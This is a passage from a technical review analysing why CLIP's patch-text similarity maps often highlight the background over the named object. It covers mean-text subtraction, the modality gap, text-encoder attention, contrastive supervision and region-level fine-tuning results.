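3. Average the products over the classes with these weights: $R_{p,j} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_c w_c F_{p,c,j}$.
4. Subtract this average from the products for every class.
5. Add up the channels: $S_{p,c} = \sum_j (F_{p,c,j} - R_{p,j})$.

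The result then goes through the usual enlargement and rescaling.

Every step after the weights is linear, so the procedure reduces to

$$S_{p,c} = x_p\cdot t_c - \sum_k s_k\,(x_p\cdot t_k) = x_p\cdot\Big(t_c - \sum_k s_k t_k\Big).$$

Feature surgery subtracts one weighted average map from each text's map, which is the same as subtracting an average text vector before drawing the maps. Despite its name, it does not pick out and delete redundant channels.

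Li and colleagues noticed that strong classes cause false activations in other classes' maps, so the weights give more influence to classes that match the whole image. The effect is mild at a softmax scale of 2, where a class with an image-level cosine of 0.30 gets only 1.22 times the weight of a class with 0.20. Changing the scale to other values between 1 and 10 moved mSC on COCO by just 0.12 points.

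With equal weights and only two texts, the arithmetic is simple:

| | "dog" | "car" | Mean | "dog" minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object patch | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 | +0.02 |
| Background patch | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 |

In the original "dog" map, the background is brighter than the dog by 0.04. After the subtraction, the dog is brighter by 0.02. The background patch scored high for "dog", but it scored the same for "car", so its score was not specific to dogs.

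Subtraction can also work where flipping fails. In the earlier segmentation example, the dog patch had cosines of 0.19 with "dog" and 0.16 with "grass", and the grass patch had cosines of 0.23 with "dog" and 0.26 with "grass". Flipping corrected the "dog" map but inverted the "grass" map. After subtracting each patch's mean cosine over the two prompts, the named region scores 0.03 higher than the other in both maps.

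### Labels stay the same, and the list matters

The subtraction takes the same amount from every class's score at a given patch, so it cannot change which class scores highest there. In the example, "dog" scores 0.04 higher than "car" on the object patch both before and after the subtraction. Li and colleagues call the subtracted part a "common bias" and leave out the subtraction when they segment images.

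*From What to How* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to whole-image vectors. To name the concept that a component of CLIP responds to, it subtracts the similarity with an empty prompt from the similarity with each candidate label. The subtraction shows whether the top label fits better than no text at all, but it doesn't change which label scores highest.

Splitting each cosine $m_{p,c}$ into three parts makes the difference between heatmaps and labels clearer:

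$$m_{p,c} = a_p + b_c + r_{p,c}.$$

Here $a_p$ is the patch's average score over all the texts, $b_c$ is how far text $c$'s average score over the whole image lies above or below the average for all texts, and $r_{p,c}$ is the part specific to that patch and text. In a heatmap for one text, $b_c$ is constant, so rescaling removes it. When texts are compared at one patch, $a_p$ is constant, so it has no effect. Only $r_{p,c}$ affects both the heatmap and the comparison. Feature surgery with equal weights removes $a_p$, so it corrects an inverted map only if $a_p$ is the main cause of the inversion.

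CLIP's final patch vectors have other faults. In the box test by Liu and colleagues, the vectors matched the right class name best for only 11.3% of objects with ViT-B/16 and 8.7% with ViT-L/14. Removing $a_p$ would leave both figures unchanged. It can still improve a heatmap, because the dog only has to score higher for "dog" than the lawn does, even if the dog scores higher for some other name.

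The corrected map also depends on the list of texts. For example, the list could contain "dog" and "puppy" instead of "dog" and "car". If the object patch scores 0.22 for "dog" and 0.23 for "puppy", and the background scores 0.26 for both, the corrected "dog" map is -0.005 on the object and 0 on the background. The map is still inverted because the subtraction has removed nearly everything that makes the patch look like a dog. The same photograph, model and prompt can therefore give different maps with the 20 classes of VOC and the 80 of COCO.

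When there is only one text, subtracting the mean leaves zero everywhere, so Li and colleagues subtract the empty-string map instead. They did this when turning heatmaps into point prompts for the segmentation model SAM and when drawing maps for whole captions.

A corrected map shows where the image matches one text better than it matches the others. Users often want to know this, but the map no longer directly shows the cosine that CLIP computes for one image and one text. It can also mislead when the named object is absent. In the two-text example, the "car" map is -0.02 on the dog and 0 on the background, so rescaling turns the background bright red although the image contains no car.

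### How much the subtraction adds

Li and colleagues tested the correction on PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16. All values are in percent:

| Version | mSC | mIoU | Recognition, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | -16.73 | 15.76 | 47.09 |
| Attention change | +31.15 | 43.47 | 47.09 |
| Attention change and subtraction | +34.32 | 46.28 | 52.61 |

The subtraction adds 3.17 points of mSC to maps that are already the right way round. Removing stray spots could produce a gain this large, because they pull mSC toward zero. The result fits Li and colleagues' claim that shared features cause noise.

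The table provides little evidence about inversion because it has no row for the subtraction alone, and the order of the two changes could matter a great deal. The attention change may already have removed most of the background's advantage, including the part that all texts share. The subtraction might have raised the score by three points or by thirty if it had been applied first.

The recognition results use the original CLS vector, but they are not good evidence about shared features in unmodified CLIP. On NUS-Wide, another collection of photographs with several labels each, the subtraction raised mAP from 35.58% to 47.19% with ViT-B/16 and from 32.75% to 39.99% with ResNet-50. In these tests it replaced a softmax over the classes. Anything added equally to every class already has no effect on a softmax, so the gain must have another source. One possibility is that in a softmax, a high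 score for one label lowers the others in the same picture, which hurts when several labels are correct.

Later work does not seem to have filled the gap. *ReCLIP++* (2024) trains a correction for CLIP's bias in segmentation, but its baseline removes the queries and keys from the last attention layer and uses the value features, so its results cannot show what a correction does to the ordinary similarity map. The missing experiment would measure mSC before and after the subtraction. It needs only the original patch vectors, the average text vector and the outlines that Li and colleagues already used.

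### Attention in the text encoder

If part of the similarity is the same for every text, the text vectors must have something in common. To look for a cause in the text encoder, Lee and Choi measured how the EOS token, whose final vector represents the text, distributes its attention in the last layer. They averaged the results over the RefCOCO validation set, using prompts of the form "Please segment the player wearing green cleats".

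The EOS token gave 0.68 of its attention to the start token, 0.15 to instruction words such as "please" and "segment", and only 0.14 to the words that describe the object. In one layer-by-layer example, the start token dominated from the second layer on. Lee and Choi argue that this attention pattern keeps the EOS token from encoding the text's meaning and so strengthens the reversal.

Each token in CLIP's text encoder can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The start token comes first, so at every layer, its vector is the same for all texts. Any content the EOS token takes from it is therefore shared by all texts. The empty string fits this account well, because its EOS token can attend only to the start token and itself.

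However, an attention weight of 0.68 does not mean that 68% of the text vector is shared. The amount that reaches the EOS token also depends on the length of the start token's value vector, which Lee and Choi don't report. If that vector is close to zero, the start token takes up attention but adds almost nothing to the EOS token. The residual connection also preserves what the EOS token gathered in earlier layers. CLIP's text vectors clearly contain the object's name in some form, since CLIP classifies images by comparing them with these vectors.

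The weights also don't explain why shared content would favour the background. If $u$ is the content that all text vectors share, it adds $x_p\cdot u$ to the similarity of patch $p$. This raises the background relative to the object only if background patches are more similar to $u$ than object patches are. A text vector that only lacked information about the object would give a flat map rather than an inverted one.

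Unlike most of the other possible causes, a cause on the text side could apply to both CLIP's ResNets and its vision transformers, because both use the same kind of text encoder.

### The offset between image and text vectors

Text vectors also have a lot in common for a more general reason. Image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of CLIP's joint space, and the offset between them is called the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (2022), an early study of this gap, trained models with CLIP's objective and between 64 and 512 dimensions, and found that the distance between the two groups stayed close to 0.35 across that range.

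*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports average cosine similarities for the CLIP vectors of COCO images and captions. The average was around 0.3 between images, around 0.3 between captions, and around zero between images and captions. Subtracting the mean image vector from each image vector and the mean caption vector from each caption vector, then rescaling the results to length 1, brought all these averages to zero.

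The average cosine roughly indicates the size of the shared part. If many vectors of length 1 have an average cosine of 0.3, their mean has a length of about $\sqrt{0.3}\approx0.55$, and the part that distinguishes one caption from another has a typical length of $\sqrt{0.7}\approx0.84$. Prompts that put different class names in the same template share most of their words, so their mean is probably longer.

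If $\bar t$ is the mean text vector, then $x_p\cdot\bar t$ is the patch average $a_p$ from above. The crowding of text vectors in one region therefore explains why maps for different texts can look alike, but not why they favour the background, which depends on how $x_p\cdot\bar t$ varies across the picture.

Closing the gap is not quite the same as subtracting the mean text. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, studied a correction that moves images and texts toward each other along the gap vector $g$, the mean image vector minus the mean text vector. With a strength of $\alpha$, and before any rescaling to length 1, the score becomes

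$$(x-\alpha g)\cdot(t_c+\alpha g) = x\cdot t_c+\alpha\,x\cdot g-\alpha\,g\cdot t_c-\alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

When one image is compared with many classes, only the third term changes the ranking of the classes. On ten classification datasets with ViT-B/32, Sato and colleagues found that strong corrections lowered accuracy. They also found that the classes the third term favours tended to attract too many predictions, with an average rank correlation of 0.74.

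Sato and colleagues did not test patches. For one text and many patches, only the second term matters. With $x_p$ in place of $x$, this term becomes $\alpha\,(x_p\cdot\bar x-x_p\cdot\bar t)$, where $\bar x$ is the mean image vector. The correction subtracts some of the shared text component but adds the patch's similarity to the average image. If background patches are also more similar to the average image, the correction could brighten them again.

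The offset cannot be the only cause of the background bias. Lee and Choi found that object patches also rank low by similarity to the CLS vector. The patch and CLS vectors both come from the image encoder, so there is no image-text gap between them.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews explanations ranging from the narrow cones in which untrained encoders place their outputs to the training loss. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) supports the training loss explanation. It describes a model that started with no gap and was trained on pairs of images, with a second image encoder replacing the text encoder. Once training had brought the loss to zero, a flat boundary perfectly separated the two encoders' outputs, so a gap can arise without text.

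In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) come closest to a practical test of the subtraction on patches. They hid a concept such as "smiling" in a photograph to see how another model's output changed. To find the concept, they subtracted the mean vector of a large, fixed set of words from the concept's text vector, which avoids depending on a short list of classes. They then made the vectors of different concepts perpendicular to one another, compared them with patch vectors from SigLIP, and hid the patches that scored more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, about 7% of the picture.

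Tokas and colleagues measured effects that agreed better with those from properly outlined regions than the results of two earlier methods did. This would be surprising if the highest-scoring patches usually lay in the background, as they do in CLIP's unmodified maps. But the second adjustment may have contributed as much as the subtraction, and agreement between effects doesn't measure where the highest-scoring patches lie. Tokas and colleagues also warn that the two adjustments can be unnecessary or even add noise, depending on the model.

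## Does the contrastive objective leave patches without spatial supervision?

Training could in principle have corrected a background patch that matches "a dog" better than the dog does. One explanation for why it didn't is that the contrastive loss never compares a patch with a word. Li and colleagues, for example, blame the wrong links between patches in the attention step on a "lack of local supervision".

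The contrastive loss barely constrains the final patch vectors, so it permits inverted maps. But image classifiers also learn from whole-image labels, and their maps usually highlight the object, so the lack of spatial supervision can't be the whole cause. Fine-tuning CLIP with local losses makes it much better at recognising regions, but no published work seems to measure whether this changes the sign of its heatmaps.

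### What the loss reaches

A CLIP model with a vision transformer doesn't use the final patch vectors to compute its score, so training can change a patch's representation only through the information that reaches the CLS token from it, either directly or through other patches. In a 12-block model, the loss shapes the eleventh block's patch outputs only as inputs to the twelfth block's keys and values.

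All tokens go through the same weights, but the loss adjusts the last feed-forward network only for its effect on the CLS vector. A similarity map then applies this network to patch vectors, although its outputs for those vectors never affected the loss.

### One score, many maps

Even where patches do affect the score, the score depends only on their combined effect. As a simplification, suppose that it is a weighted sum of patch scores $m_p$:

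$$s=\sum_p a_p m_p,\qquad \sum_p a_p=1.$$

If the object and the background each have half the weight, a correct map and an inverted one can give the same result:

$$0.5\times0.7+0.5\times(-0.1)=0.3=0.5\times(-0.1)+0.5\times0.7.$$

The first sum gives the object 0.7 and the background -0.1, and the second reverses them. The loss cannot tell them apart.

When patches are weighted unequally, the contrastive objective can distinguish a correct map from an inverted one. If the object has 90% of the weight, the patches' weighted average similarity to the caption is 0.62 for the correct map and -0.02 for the inverted one, so pulling the image toward its caption favours the correct map. But this affects what patches contribute to the CLS token, not their final vectors. Liu and colleagues found that these contributions do favour the object.

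Other photographs also limit which patch scores are possible. Suppose a second picture shows only the lawn and should score -0.1 for "a dog". If a grass patch's score depended on the grass alone, it would have to be -0.1 in both pictures, leaving 0.7 for the dog. The inverted solution would wrongly give the empty lawn 0.7.

Attention removes this constraint because it lets a grass patch's score depend on the whole picture. The patch can score 0.7 when there is a dog nearby and -0.1 when there isn't, so both pictures get the right score even though the map for the dog picture is inverted. Something similar can happen in ResNets, since a vector in ResNet-50's final grid can depend on most of the photograph.

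A lack of patch supervision therefore matters most in networks that mix information across the image before computing the score. Consistent with this, when Shi and colleagues limited attention to small windows, the most similar patch fell on the object more often.

### Does the gradient follow attention?

Lee and Choi propose a more specific mechanism. They write the CLS vector as $E=\sum_j\alpha_j v_j$, where $\alpha_j$ is the CLS token's attention weight on patch $j$ and $v_j$ is the patch's value. With $t$ for the text vector, the chain rule then gives approximately

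$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial v_j}\approx\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\cos(E,t)}\cdot\frac{\partial\cos(E,t)}{\partial E}\cdot\alpha_j.$$

A patch with an attention weight of 0.05 gets fifty times as much gradient as one with a weight of 0.001. Lee and Choi argue that training aligns heavily attended patches with the text. Object patches receive weaker gradients, so they keep their local detail but stay poorly aligned with the text.

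Some evidence supports the premise that the CLS token neglects objects. In the *Grad-ECLIP* tests, the brightest point of CLIP's raw attention map was rarely on the object. In the example maps in *DeCLIP*, Wang and colleagues saw the CLS token's attention shift from the main object to a few background patches, starting at the seventh layer.

The formula leaves out part of the gradient. Changing a patch also changes its key, and therefore how much attention it receives. For one attention head, let $x_j$ be the patch's normalised input, $q$ the CLS query, $o$ the head's output and $g$ the loss gradient at that output. The full expression for the patch's effect on the CLS token is

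$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_j}=\alpha_j\left[gW_v^{\top}+\frac{g\cdot(v_j-o)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,qW_k^{\top}\right].$$

The second term is the one that Lee and Choi omit. It also contains $\alpha_j$, so their scaling argument survives within a single head.

The larger problem is that the formula covers only one attention step. The CLS token attends to patches in all twelve blocks of ViT-B/16, and in layer 6 its attention is still spread widely over the image. Object patches can therefore receive gradient in earlier blocks even if the CLS token gives them little attention in later ones. They can also receive gradient through other patches.

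Gradients also update the network's weights, not the patch vectors. All patches share these weights, so an update that comes mostly from a well-attended patch of grass also changes how the encoder processes the dog. The similarity map uses the final patch outputs, where the gradient is zero whether or not the CLS token attended to the patch.

The argument explains weak alignment better than a reversed order. Most background patches also receive little attention, so object patches should match the text about as badly as they do. Suppose that 20 of ViT-L/14's 576 patches receive nearly all the attention and rank highest. If the other 556 were in random order, object patches among them would have an average rank of about 299, but Lee and Choi found that object patches ranked near the bottom.

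In the layers where the CLS token's attention shifts away from the object, it concentrates on a few patches. The mechanism could produce an inverted map if that attention were spread evenly over most of the background. Since it isn't, something else must give the object lower values than the rest of the background.

### Why classifiers find their objects

Li and colleagues point out that CLIP's inverted maps conflict with earlier work on class activation maps, which locate objects in images using networks trained only on whole-image labels. Zhou and colleagues did this with average-pooling networks.

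In those networks, every position in the map enters the class score, whereas the final patch vectors of a transformer CLIP don't. That difference doesn't answer the objection, because a standard vision-transformer classifier also uses only the CLS token, so its final patch vectors receive no direct supervision either. Schaffer and colleagues found that patch maps from such classifiers still favour the object in about 98% of images, compared with 2.0% for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16.

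This also limits two other explanations for inverted maps, which are that CLIP pools with attention and that its heatmaps use vectors that training never compared with text. The classifiers' CLS token also pools with attention, and their patch maps also use vectors outside the loss, so neither feature can be enough to invert a map.

CLIP differs more clearly from an ImageNet classifier in its training text. In ImageNet, a terrier has the same label on a lawn, a sofa or a beach, so the surroundings are a less reliable clue to the label. CLIP's captions often describe the scene, and a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs will usually contain many dogs, so the surroundings help to match each photograph with its own caption. CLIP's training therefore favors encoding the background more than ImageNet training does.

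Captions also contain words that don't correspond to any region of the image. *Fine-Grained CLIP Fine-Tuning with Self-Annotated Region Alignment* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Beer and bananas are prepared for dinner on Tuesday". In its heatmaps for single words, the highest value was 0.209 for "bananas" and 0.115 for "beer", but 0.036 for "dinner" and 0.017 for "Tuesday".

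Scene captions can explain why grass matches "a park", but not directly why it matches "a dog" better than the dog does. Perhaps dogs and parks often appear in the same captions, which could bring the text vector for "a dog" closer to image features of grass. If so, a lawn should match "a dog" much better than it matches "a toaster". However, several sets of example maps look alike for different texts, which suggests such associations are at most part of the cause.

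CLIP also differs from a classifier in having an open vocabulary. A classifier learns a separate vector for each class and fits it directly to the images. CLIP computes every text vector with one encoder, and a patch can match the component these vectors share without matching the word in the prompt.

Comparing existing models cannot separate these possibilities, because CLIP and the classifiers also differ in their training images and loss. A better test would be to train the same transformer twice on ImageNet, once with class labels and once contrastively with captions such as "a photo of a terrier". If only the contrastive model gave inverted maps, the inversion would not require scene captions. There seem to be no published results from such a test.

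### Training on phrases and regions

Researchers can test the role of missing supervision by adding a local loss, leaving the encoder's architecture unchanged, and comparing the result with a control model trained on the same data with only the whole-image loss. Both models must use the same method to obtain patch vectors, since Li and colleagues showed that changing the last layers can correct an inverted map without any training.

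Zhao and colleagues include such a control for their method, SFF-CLIP. They started from EVA-CLIP, a later CLIP-type model, and fine-tuned it on COCO images with captions. For each caption, the method:

1. extracts up to five phrases, such as "black car";
2. makes a Grad-ECLIP heatmap for each phrase;
3. uses the heatmap as weights to combine the patch vectors into one region vector;
4. trains the region vector to match its own phrase and not the others in the batch.

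The usual whole-image loss continues alongside this. The control, called CLIP-g, uses only the whole-image loss. With ViT-B/16, the results in percent were:

| Fine-tuning | Object in a COCO box, correct class | Object in a COCO outline, correct class | Flickr30k, correct image found for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 30.6 | 73.6 |
| Whole-image loss (CLIP-g) | 44.7 | 33.4 | 76.9 |
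| Whole-image and phrase losses (SFF-CLIP) | 62.2 | 52.1 | 77.4 |

The last two models match whole images with captions about equally well but differ by 17.5 points in recognising objects in boxes. This is good evidence that whole-image performance leaves patch vectors largely undetermined.

The local training signal comes from the model's own heatmaps, so EVA-CLIP must already contain useful information about where objects are. The phrase loss helps put that information into the patch vectors.

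The quality of the signal matters too. The method gives less weight to phrases with weak heatmaps, such as "Tuesday". Accuracy on boxes was 57.8% with this weighting. In an ablation without it, accuracy fell to 39.5%, which is lower than before fine-tuning.

These scores don't show whether a heatmap is inverted, because region classification, like segmentation, compares several texts at one place. Zhao and colleagues show similarity maps for "car" and "tree" in one photograph. In the maps from the original model and CLIP-g, many locations unrelated to the text are bright. SFF-CLIP removes many of these background matches, but Zhao and colleagues don't report average similarities for the object and the background.

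### When a local loss is not enough

*β-CLIP* shows that using patches in the loss doesn't guarantee better patch vectors. Zohra and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on about 1.2 million images with long captions, which they split into sentences and phrases. During training, an extra attention block uses each piece of text as a query to collect content from the patches, and the loss compares the result with the text. The block is removed after training.

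They tested the model on FG-OVD, where it must match a region with the right description among ten similar but wrong ones. A random guess would be right about 9% of the time. On the hardest version, accuracy was:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 12.0% |
| Whole-image loss, full captions | 22.0% |
| Patch-based loss, full captions only | 22.0% |
| Patch-based loss with sentences and phrases, $\beta=0.5$ | 30.9% |
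| Patch-based loss with sentences and phrases, $\beta=0$ | 3.6% |

All the patch-based versions also keep the whole-image loss. More than half of the improvement from 12.0% to 30.9% appears with the whole-image loss alone, so it must come from the new data and further training. With only full captions, the patch-based loss adds nothing on this test, and the rest of the improvement depends on adding shorter texts.

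The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss also treats other texts from the same image as correct matches. At $\beta=0$, each text has to match only the vector that the extra block collected for it, and accuracy falls below chance. Zohra and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The extra block may also contribute, because it can transform the patch vectors before the loss compares its output with the text. The patch vectors themselves therefore don't have to match the text, but the test uses them without that block.

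In the example heatmaps, the best version for this test suppresses much of the background that the original and the whole-image control highlight. A second version, which scores each image-text pair independently, still produces diffuse maps when trained with only the caption and five sentences, but its maps improve when Zohra and colleagues add thirty phrases. This suggests that specific texts help, though the paper doesn't report signed scores for any map.

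### Better segmentation from training or from a different readout

*DeCLIP* gives the patches local supervision without any text. Wang and colleagues divide an image into between 1 and 36 crops and compute a CLS vector for each crop with the original model. They then train the patch vectors in the corresponding part of the full image to match that CLS vector. A second loss makes the similarities between patches resemble those in DINOv2.

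With its ordinary patch vectors, EVA-CLIP had an average mIoU of 18.9% on eight segmentation benchmarks. Applying ClearCLIP's last block, which has no residual connection or feed-forward network, raised this to 34.7% without training. DeCLIP, which uses a similar block and adds training, reached 41.9%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from changing the last block, and the remaining 7.2 points from training.

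Local losses can also have conflicting effects. Wang and colleagues found that, compared with crop matching alone, training the same features with both losses raised segmentation on PASCAL Context from 29.4% to 32.4% but lowered accuracy in classifying COCO objects from 69.5% to 65.6%. Applying the losses to separate features inside the attention step improved both scores, to 35.3% and 75.0%.

Wang and colleagues' extended version of *DeCLIP* reports that the gradients of the two losses conflicted during about 51.2% of training. This is weak evidence that the losses conflict more than chance would predict, because unrelated gradients would also point in partly opposite directions about half the time. The drop in classification accuracy is better evidence.

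A region loss can teach a model what an area shows without teaching it where the object ends. Earlier region-based methods made the patches around a photographed bird resemble the bird, so Wang and colleagues expect most of the surrounding pixels to be labelled "bird". Such a model could classify the region correctly and still give a poor heatmap.

### The missing measurement

The clearest measured change of sign after training comes from Li and colleagues' max-pooling experiments, in which the image encoder stayed frozen. The fine-tuning studies SFF-CLIP, β-CLIP and DeCLIP don't report mSC or a similar signed measure. SFF-CLIP and DeCLIP also start from EVA-CLIP, for which there seem to be no published mSC values, so it's unclear how strongly its maps were inverted before fine-tuning.

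All three methods also take patch vectors from a modified last block. SFF-CLIP, for example, removes the attention between tokens there and uses the value path. Its phrase loss therefore doesn't directly train the final patch vectors used in the ordinary similarity map. That map could remain inverted even if the modified vectors gave a correct one.

A decisive test would measure mSC for both SFF-CLIP and CLIP-g, each with the ordinary and the modified last block. If mSC with the ordinary block became positive only after training with the phrase loss, that would be strong evidence that local supervision can correct the inversion. If mSC were positive for both models with the modified block, the readout would be the more important factor.

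Newer encoders are trained with other local losses, but there seem to be no published mSC values for SigLIP 2, TIPS or Meta's Perception Encoder. Zhao and colleagues describe SigLIP 2 as a model trained to match regions with captions, but they use it only as a baseline for object detection and for matching whole images with captions.

TIPS could help to show what kind of local supervision matters. *TIPSv2* (2026) gives its training loss as

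$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}}.$$

The first term of the TIPS loss matches whole images with texts, and the second makes the vectors of small crops agree with a teacher network's vector for the full image. The third trains the model to predict the teacher's vectors for randomly hidden patches, which supervises patches directly without comparing them with words. If TIPS still had inverted maps, this kind of patch supervision would not be enough to prevent them.
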